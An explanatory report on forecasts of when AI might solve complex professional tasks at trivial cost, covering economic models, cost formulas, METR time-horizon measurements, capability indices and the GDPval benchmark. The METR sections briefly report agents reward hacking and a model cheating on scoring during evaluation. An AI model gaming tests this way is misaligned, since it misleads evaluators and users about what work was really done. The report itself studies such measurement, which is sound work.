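# When AI might solve complex cognitive problems at trivial cost: the forecasts and their evidence

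## What the claim says and what would make it true

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the 2020s write software, draft contracts and analyse company accounts. Economists, forecasters and AI developers disagree about how far and how fast these abilities will grow. They often assume in their arguments that AI will at some date solve complex cognitive problems at trivial cost. A complex cognitive problem here means one that takes a trained professional hours or days and that she could solve entirely at a computer. This excludes surgery and live courtroom advocacy because someone has to be in the room.

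A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Developers measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The running cost of a task is what the user pays for the computation in one attempt, so an agent that reads and writes two million tokens at an average price of $3 per million has a running cost of $6. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. The best-known benchmark for paid work is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company OpenAI. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, are each based on something a professional had produced, and take an expert about seven hours on average.

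### What economists build on the premise

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. They break human work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computation a machine needs for each. In their model, machines can do the tasks below a certain threshold at any given time, and only people can do the rest. The threshold rises exponentially.

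If the ranking has no most complex task, and enough of the work is in very complex tasks, people always have something left to do and wages can rise forever. If it does have one, the threshold passes that task in finite time and wages fall to what an equivalent unit of capital earns. The fall can start well before that point. In one illustration, with ten units of capital for every unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do roughly 83% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

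Korinek and Suh took their timing from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Their baseline scenario reaches full automation in 20 years and their aggressive scenario in 5. The date is an input to the model, so the model can't be evidence for it. The quality of the machines' work is also an input. In the equations, either machines can't do a task at all or a unit of capital does it exactly as well as a unit of labour. The model doesn't include failed attempts or time spent checking the output.

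Other economists accept the premise but dispute what follows from it. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Kording and Marinescu (2025) allow for the possibility that AI replaces people in all "intelligence tasks", meaning tasks that someone could do remotely. They say the price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. They still expect the gains to level off, because intelligence needs physical things to act on. For example, better teaching materials can help a school only so much if the number of teachers and classrooms stays the same.

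In their model, output Y combines physical production P and intelligence I:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of the physical side, and ρ determines how easily one input can substitute for the other. When ρ is negative, the two are complements. As I grows without limit, the second term then vanishes and Y approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P, a finite number. For instance, with equal weights and ρ = −1, an economy that starts with P and I both at 1 can at most double its output through unlimited growth in intelligence. How far this result applies to the real economy depends on ρ. Kording and Marinescu take its value from estimates of how capital and labour substitute for each other in manufacturing, which is a reasonable stand-in but not a measurement of how intelligence and physical inputs do.

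Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find a similar limit on growth using a different model. In their model, output depends on every task, so the slowest remaining human task holds back total output even when machines do most of the others. When they calibrate the model to past US experience, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

These limits concern what cheap cognition would be worth. Whether and when it becomes cheap is a separate question, which the three papers handle differently. Korinek and Suh take their dates from Hinton. Kording and Marinescu test several growth rates for the stock of AI capital, such as a doubling every six months or every 24. Jones and Tonetti use a model in which automation speeds up, and they calibrate it to their own account of past automation in the US.

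### Where the dates come from

Some forecasters plot a measured quantity, such as a benchmark score or the price of a token, against time and extend the line. Others collect expert judgement, either from a single authority, as with Hinton's estimate of 5 to 20 years, or through surveys and forecasting platforms. The best-known surveys ask AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Still others build quantitative models that calculate a date from inputs such as computing power and research effort. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, for example, represents the feedback loop in which more capable AI makes AI research more productive, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

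The methods overlap. Quantitative models contain extrapolated trends, and their builders fill the gaps with judgement. Narrative scenarios, which trace one path year by year, draw on trends, models and judgement. Supporters value them because a critic has to name the step she finds implausible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* records the sceptics' reply that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. The same worry applies to the premise economists build on, because it combines several claims.

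### Four conditions

For AI to solve a class of complex problems at trivial cost, four things have to hold:

1. AI can do the task, in the sense that at least some attempts produce an acceptable result.
2. It does so dependably, on nearly every attempt and across nearly every task of the class.
3. The computation runs cheaply.
4. The result needs little human checking.

A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in five meets the first condition but fails the second. A system might solve every problem in a field but use $5,000 of computation on each. A model might be right 99 times in 100 at a cost of pennies, while a law firm partner still reads every page because she is liable for the one error.

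Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) centre their theory in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* on that last case. In their account, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely were ones whose output a person can judge in seconds: chat, images and short pieces of code. This fits the theory but doesn't establish it, since these were also among the easiest things for the models to produce. Some checks also don't need a person. A program with a thorough set of automatic tests, or a proof written so that a computer can verify each line, costs very little to check however long it took to write. The fourth condition may therefore hold in parts of software and mathematics long before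 it holds for legal advice.

### Cheaper than a human, and trivial

AI can be cheap enough to replace a person without being trivially cheap, though the two are often treated as the same thing. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. In its model, AGI means only that every kind of work can be done with a finite amount of computation, and some work may still be too expensive to hand over. In the long run, pay is tied to the computation needed to replace the worker, which is scarce and has other uses. Average wages end up higher than before AGI, while labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. That drastic result does not require problem-solving to be almost free.

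A forecast that AI will solve problems at "trivial" cost can't be tested unless "trivial" is given a number. We can use two thresholds, 10% and 1% of what a human professional costs for the same job, which would be $60 and $6 on a $600 job. At 10%, a firm can buy ten analyses for what it used to pay for one. At 1%, hardly anyone would stop to ask whether an analysis is worth buying, which is closer to what "trivial" suggests. Both thresholds are conventions. A cost between 10% and 100% is lower than a human's but not trivial.

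### The cost per accepted solution

The relevant cost for these yardsticks is that of a usable solution, including failed attempts. Here *a* is the cost of running one attempt, *v* is the cost of checking it, *p* is the probability that it is good enough, and *h* is the cost of having a human do the whole job.

Suppose the user keeps trying until an attempt passes. She always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The sum of that series is 1/p, the expected number of attempts, and she pays for computation and checking each time:

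cost with retries = (a + v)/p

Or she tries once and, if the result is no good, gives the job to a human:

cost with human fallback = a + v + (1 − p)h

Patwardhan and colleagues derive both expressions in the appendix to their benchmark. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version, the running cost divided by the probability of success, with no term for checking. This suits its material, which is mostly questions with known answers that cost almost nothing to mark. A client paying for an answer doesn't already have one to check against.

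The checking cost v should include more than reading the result. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study that prices AI output on professional tasks, records the time an expert working with AI spends on setup, prompting, monitoring, review, correction and waiting for the machine.

Suppose a job takes a professional eight hours at $75 an hour, so h = $600. An AI agent attempts it for a = $6. Checking the attempt takes the professional an hour, so v = $75. This ratio of checking cost to job cost favors the AI compared with the measurements of Patwardhan and colleagues, in which review cost an average of $86 on work worth $361. Half of the attempts are good enough, so p = 0.5.

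With retries, an accepted solution costs (6 + 75)/0.5 = $162. With human fallback, it costs 6 + 75 + 0.5 × 600 = $381. If the price of computation falls tenfold, to 60 cents an attempt, these figures become about $151 and $376. The running cost was already 1% of the human cost before the price cut, and an accepted solution still costs at least a quarter of the human cost after it.

| Change to the example | Retry until success | Human fallback |
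|---|---|---|
| None (a = $6, v = $75, p = 0.5) | $162 (27% of h) | $381 (64%) |
| Computation ten times cheaper | $151 (25%) | $376 (63%) |
| Checking ten times cheaper | $27 (4.5%) | $314 (52%) |
| Success rate up to 95% | $85 (14%) | $111 (19%) |
| All of these together | $8.50 (1.4%) | $38 (6%) |

Cheaper checking saves by far the most for someone who retries, while a higher success rate matters most for someone who falls back on a human. Either change alone saves more than any fall in the price of computation could, because the two routes still cost $150 and $375 when a is zero. Even all three improvements together bring the cost below the 10% yardstick but not the 1% one.

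The formulas also give minimum requirements. With human fallback, the cost is at least (1 − p)h, so reaching 10% of h requires a success rate of at least 90%, and reaching 1% requires at least 99%, even if computation and checking are free. With retries, the cost is at least v/p. One percent of an eight-hour job is just under five minutes of the professional's time, which has to cover checking every attempt.

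Most users would do something in between, such as trying two or three times before giving up. Their cost is a weighted average of $162 and $600, where the weight on $600, the human price, is the chance that every attempt fails. With two attempts, it is about $272. All of these strategies therefore cost less than hiring the human under the same condition, a + v < p × h, which the example meets easily at $81 against $300. AI can pass this test for "cheaper than a human" by a wide margin while its cost is still far from trivial, which is one reason the two claims get confused.

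The value of p depends on how good the user needs the work to be. Patwardhan and colleagues used the rate at which experts preferred the model's work to a human professional's, which is a high standard. When other experts reviewed the work that had lost such comparisons for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar". A client who accepts adequate work therefore has a higher p and a lower cost.

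### Where the formula can mislead

The retry formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, but real failures cluster. Suppose the 50% in the example is an average, with a success rate of 90% on half the jobs and 10% on the other half. An accepted solution then costs $90 on the easy jobs and $810 on the hard ones. The mean is $450, nearly three times the $162 that the formula gives for the average success rate. If the model never succeeds on some jobs, the expected cost of retrying is infinite. Human fallback avoids this problem, and its average cost stays at $381. An average benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to the cost of retrying unless one also knows how the failures are spread.

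Other corrections favour the AI. A professional who sees what went wrong can change her instructions, which makes the second attempt more likely to succeed, and she reviews faster with practice. For this reason, Patwardhan and colleagues say that their calculation penalises the models too heavily. They also leave out the review that human work commonly gets. Adding an hour of review to the human price in the example raises h to $675, which makes the AI look slightly better, at 24%.

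Both formulas also assume that the reviewer accepts every good attempt and rejects every bad one. But when the experts were asked which of two pieces of work was better, they agreed with one another only 71% of the time. This doesn't directly measure how often they miss errors, because two decent reports can be hard to rank while a disastrous one is easy to spot. It does suggest that whether work is good enough is often a matter of opinion.

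Undetected errors add a term u × L to the cost, where u is the probability that an accepted solution contains an error nobody caught and L is the average loss when it does. If the reviewer in the example passes one bad attempt in ten, and each of those costs $2,000 to fix, then out of every 100 attempts she accepts 50 good ones and 5 bad ones. That makes u 1 in 11, and the term adds about $182 per accepted solution. The total with retries rises from $162 to about $329, even though she accepts slightly more attempts and so needs fewer retries. An average can also hide very large losses. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their figures leave out catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields cost far more than the job itself.

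Having a second AI do the checking is the obvious way to cut v, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because systems built in similar ways tend to miss the same errors. v falls and u rises, but the user sees only the fall in v. Their theory does not settle how strongly two models' errors coincide, which is an empirical question.

The user can also skip the check. An unchecked attempt costs a + (1 − p)L, since no failures are caught. In the example, this is less than the $162 cost with checking as long as a bad answer does less than $312 of damage. If the success rate rises to 95%, the break-even damage rises to about $1,585. Better models therefore make each attempt more likely to work and also make it rational to check less. Solutions at around 1% of the human price will probably appear first in jobs where a mistake does little harm or a machine can catch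 it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to go further and deploy unverified systems where mistakes do considerable harm, because part of the loss falls on other people. A firm that leaves out that part uses too small an L, so the solution looks cheaper than it is.

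## How long a task AI can complete, and how fast that length grows

AI agents fail at long tasks more often than at short ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, suggested that this is because agents struggle to string many steps together, even though they mostly have the skills and knowledge for each one. The length of the tasks an agent can complete is therefore a useful measure of its ability. METR calls this measure the time horizon and defines it as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a stated probability (50% unless another is given). The time horizon bears on the economists' premise because the problems they have in mind take a professional hours or days. A model with a ten-minute horizon will rarely solve one, however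 little it costs to run.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with full instructions and a program that scores the result. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of the people who checked the task for faults, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates after testing new models.

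METR next builds an agent by connecting a model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it, and adjusts the set-up on a small separate group of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main collection, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the work, and they correct the scores where they find it.

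METR now has a human time and a set of successes and failures for every task. For each model, it fits a logistic curve:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ H − log₂ x)))

Here x is the time a human takes to do a task, P(x) is the predicted chance that the model completes it, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When x equals H, the exponent is zero, so P is one half.

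Because the curve uses the logarithm of x, every doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor, e^β. With β = 0.7, that factor is almost exactly two. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would then succeed on a 16-hour task 20% of the time. Its odds would be 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In general, the 80% horizon is H × 2^(−ln 4/β), so a larger β, which makes the curve steeper, brings the two horizons closer together.

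The time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

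A model with a two-hour horizon may also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes on the suite METR was using then. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, where retrying didn't help, and had mixed results on the rest.

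### The measurements so far

METR's first series, published in March 2025, began with models from 2019 and showed the frontier horizon doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software it runs the tests in, which had a small effect. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals in parentheses.

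| Model and release date | First version | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimated task length fell for the older model and rose for the newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't retested the earliest models, so it combined their old figures with the new ones.

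Most of these models were the same in both versions, but the doubling time since 2023 still shrank by a fifth, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but it considers them better overall and accepts the small change in what the number measures.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the curve-fitting that pulls estimates towards moderate values where data are thin. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which implies slower growth. The January doubling times predate the correction, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too short.

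The next jump came with Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end would put Opus 4.6 slightly behind GPT-5.2.

METR's largest revision so far dates from 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on TH2, a new collection of tasks. TH2 includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the earlier collections, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete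 tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes both figures from the technology news site The Information. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year, while seven months means a little more than threefold. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, had already estimated the recent trend at tenfold a year. It also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, though on the November figure this slowdown hasn't started. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its scores. The predicted slowdown would come once this spending took up a sizeable share of computing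 budgets, because it could then no longer grow much faster than the budgets themselves.

### Why measurements above 16 hours became unreliable

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart. It estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model often fails, and it was running out of them. METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks used in its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

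The estimate can then depend on just a few tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a collection take 16 hours, there are 20 of them, and β is 0.7. A model that solves 12 of them has a horizon of about 24 hours, while one that solves 16 has a horizon of about 63 hours. A few faulty scoring programs could account for that four-task difference. If the model solves all 20, the tasks set no upper limit on its horizon. Lee reports that David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the method, said about the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

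Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate must be lowest when those runs count as failures, highest when they count as successes, and in between when they are left out. A user whose agent cheats has no usable solution, which favours counting a failure. But the model might have done the work honestly if the scoring had left it no shortcut, in which case counting a failure understates its ability. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which is nearly 17 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months, so METR was right not to treat any of the three as a robust measurement.

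Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are slow and expensive to make. To time three professionals on a single 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for 120 hours of work, and more if some of them failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee, expressed doubt that METR staff could produce software tasks like the existing ones but long enough to measure agents through the end of 2026. Agents had already written, though not perfectly, a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run), which would take a person weeks or months. These projects are unusually well specified, so they suggest how far agents can get when the goal is completely clear, rather than what they can do with a typical project of that length.

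TH2 deals with the shortage of long tasks, but perhaps not with the shortage of human timings, because the human times for its longest tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America.

### Extending the line

If the trend continues, a short formula gives the time t until the horizon reaches a target length:

t = d × log₂(target / current)

Here d is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks of 40 hours, so going from a week to a year takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64 doublings. That is about 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and about 40 if each takes seven. Counting from November 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in mid-2028 or early 2030.

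The next table varies both inputs. A doubling time of 4.3 months corresponds to the 131 days that METR found in January for models released since 2023.

| Doubling time | Months to 2,000 hours from 10 hours | From 40 hours | From 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 28 | 20 | 16 |
| 4.3 months | 33 | 24 | 19 |
| 7 months | 54 | 40 | 30 |

An error in the starting horizon affects the forecast date less than a change in the doubling time does. If the true horizon is 10 hours rather than 40, the date comes two doublings later, or about seven months at the current pace. A return to a seven-month doubling time would make the wait from 40 hours almost twice as long.

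The calculation assumes that d stays constant, which it hasn't so far. METR defends the exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that grows ever faster until it reaches infinity at a particular date). METR also decided against an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling. It had seen no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't make one less likely, because the data would look much the same today whether growth was going to level off in 2028 or continue.

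The formula also assumes that a 2,000-hour task is the same kind of thing as a 40-hour one. By METR's definition, a 2,000-hour task would have to be a single piece of work that can't be split into independent parts, and few people are ever given one. An ordinary working year consists largely of shorter tasks, so an agent with a one-week horizon might handle much of some people's yearly work. In other occupations, even a 2,000-hour horizon might not be enough to automate the job, because the work depends on colleagues, clients and things nobody has written down.

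The target is a 50% success rate. Completing 2,000-hour tasks 80% of the time would take two more doublings if β stays at 0.7, which adds 7 months at the fast pace and 14 at the slow one. In many cases, solving a problem at trivial cost requires an even higher success rate.

The trend line describes work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The formula converts these differences into delays. If the horizon in a profession is a tenth of the horizon in software and grows at the same rate, that profession is 3.3 doublings behind, which is 12 months at the current pace or 23 months at a seven-month doubling time. If the horizon is a hundredth of software's, the delay is two years at the current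 pace or nearly four at the slower one. Someone who accepts the trend can therefore believe that AI is far behind in legal work, for example, and still expect it to reach software's current horizon within a few years. This assumes that the horizon grows as fast in law as in software, but law has far fewer tasks that can be scored automatically for training.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on much more data than time horizons, which come from one organisation and a few hundred tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Examiners use a similar method to compare students who have sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for every benchmark and an ability for every model, choosing the values that best explain all the results at once. When models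 reach full marks on an old benchmark, Epoch AI can add harder ones, so the index has no fixed ceiling like TH1.1's at 16 hours.

Epoch estimates that frontier models have gained about 14 points a year on this index since late 2024. OpenAI uses its own internal version of the index and estimates a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

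Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon went with a gain of about five ECI points. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year is one every 3.7 months. Both results are close to METR's 3.6 months, but this is only weak confirmation because the five-point rule comes from models that had both scores, so the two measures were bound to agree over the period those models cover.

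The rule is more useful for models that METR's older tasks couldn't measure. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, so a model ten points above it on the ECI should reach about 16 hours. Naam recounts that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index in this way and estimated that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam thinks, based on AI companies' records of their own work, that such conversions greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. The conversion may not predict METR's results either, because it extends a relationship beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

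METR found that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Naam notes that Anthropic spent much of this period catching up with the leading models. A company that starts behind can temporarily improve faster than the leaders, so the factor of 1.9 shouldn't go into a forecast for the whole field.

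### Are the human times right?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He says the tasks are artificial and calls the people METR timed a very small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. METR's figures support part of this criticism. By January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

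METR replies that the people it pays are skilled professionals, mostly from leading universities. It agrees that its times are probably too long, because someone who already knows a project would finish sooner than a newcomer. It therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. METR also counts only successful attempts, which may make some times too short. If the slowest people on a hard task give up, their times are left out of the average.

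How much this matters for the forecasts depends on the kind of error. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time doesn't change, and the calculation from 40 hours to 2,000 moves by only one doubling. An error that affects only the long tasks is more serious, because those tasks have the most influence on the newest models' horizons. In TH1.1, the horizon went from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. If poor estimates had made the second figure twice too high, the true doubling time between those models would have been 6.4 months, and the recent acceleration would almost disappear. Witkin's objection therefore applies most to METR's newest evidence and does little to weaken the evidence of long-run growth since 2019.

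METR can also defend its human task times with the results of its first study, in which the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model could do it. If those times were mostly noise, they wouldn't predict anything. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, notes that one of the study's authors has answered the critics at more length and maintains that its central findings stand.

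### Would other tasks give the same trend?

An independent test suggests that the choice of tasks affects the length of AI's time horizon more than its growth rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. On that benchmark, the horizon doubles every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. This is slower than METR's recent figures but faster than doubling every seven months.

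The horizons themselves are much longer on WeirdML than in METR's TH1.1. GPT-4 gets 24 minutes against 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 gets 14.5 hours against about 3.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reaches nearly 38 hours, three times METR's figure. Both sets of tasks involve writing code, so the gap would probably be bigger for work less similar to METR's tasks. A claim like "AI can now do week-long tasks" therefore means little without the name of the test. The growth rate is safer to quote, although TH1.1 showed that changing the tasks can change it too.

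### Does any scale of AI ability have equal units?

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to know whether AI is speeding up or hitting a wall, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He thinks no such scale exists for AI, a problem that better data wouldn't solve. A higher benchmark score generally indicates that a model is better, but not by how much. Lewis writes that at any point on any benchmark, a small increase in score could reflect a giant leap in ability, or the reverse. If the goal is scientific breakthroughs, for example, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding would transform the world, while raising the success rate after that would matter much less.

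Time horizons may have this problem too, because hours are equal units only of human time. The step from one hour to two and the step from 1,000 hours to 2,000 are each one doubling on METR's chart, but they may not be equally large advances in ability. A two-hour task might need a skill that one-hour tasks don't, while a 2,000-hour task might need only more of what the agent was already doing for 1,000. In that case, the horizon would rise quickly without much change in the model. Or very long projects might depend on something that current models lack entirely, and the horizon's growth would slow however steady it had been before.

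The objection applies more strongly to the ECI, because its points have no meaning outside the index. Naam observes that Epoch designed the index to reflect exponential growth in capabilities, so the steady rise of 14 points a year is partly a result of that design. The finding that Anthropic's scores grow 1.9 times as fast as before also depends on the scale. If the scale were stretched unevenly but kept all the models in the same order, the factor could be 1.2 or 3.

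To forecast when AI will complete tasks of a particular length, forecasters need a target that people can tell a model has reached, such as a 50% success rate on a stated collection of 200-hour tasks. They also need a regular pattern in the dates when models reached earlier targets. They don't need to measure ability in equal units. METR's chart has shown such a pattern since 2019, though the pace has changed during that time. Lewis's argument leaves open whether the pattern will continue, but it undercuts the common inference that a straight line on the chart means AI's general ability is growing exponentially.

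## How AI scores on work taken from paid professions

Time horizons mostly describe work in computing. The best-known tests for other fields are exam-style benchmarks, whose questions each have one correct answer. Frontier models now do very well on them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 model answers 96% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. It scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, and 40.9% on OpenAI's own set of data science tasks.

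Researchers have begun to build tests from work that clients or employers had paid for, because exam questions leave out much of what such work involves. An exam question supplies the facts, makes clear what kind of answer is wanted, and is finished once the answer is written. A lawyer drafting a contract has to find out which of the client's documents matter, decide what the client needs and produce a file the client can sign. Errors also matter more in paid work. Ten wrong answers out of a hundred is still a good exam result, but a company valuation with one wrong figure in ten is useless.

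### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's 44 occupations by taking the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and picking the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. The occupations include lawyers, accountants, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into an illustrated PDF guide to managing reservations.

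The 2025 scores come from 220 of these tasks. Experts in the occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which took over an hour per comparison. Each model made three attempts at every task, and three experts graded each attempt. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits, and Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name.

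Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the best models as approaching parity, which they put at 50%. Since ties count in the model's favour, true parity should be slightly higher. For example, if two equally good workers tie in 10% of comparisons, each wins 45% and scores 55% once ties are included.

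Scores for OpenAI's own models had risen roughly linearly up to that point. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Scores have kept rising since. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues reports roughly 74% for the top model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

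The poster describes grading by experts, while OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 gives only the scores, not how they were graded. If software did the grading, the new figures aren't strictly comparable with those of 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other, but they don't consider it a full substitute. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a separate version called GDPval-AA. It ranks models by Elo score, a rating system borrowed from chess, according to LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA*. This ranking shows which models are better than others, but not whether any of them matches a professional.

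The 2025 results also varied with the task and the instructions. Win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Telling GPT-5 to check its files for errors before submitting them, along with a few changes to its tools, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

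Much of GPT-5's losing work was still usable. Its win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of the time. When other experts rated a sample of the losing work, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If that share holds for all the losses, less than a fifth of GPT-5's work was unfit for use.

### The Remote Labor Index

AI does far worse on a second test, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mainly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs, browser games and data analysis. They took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and are worth $143,991 in total.

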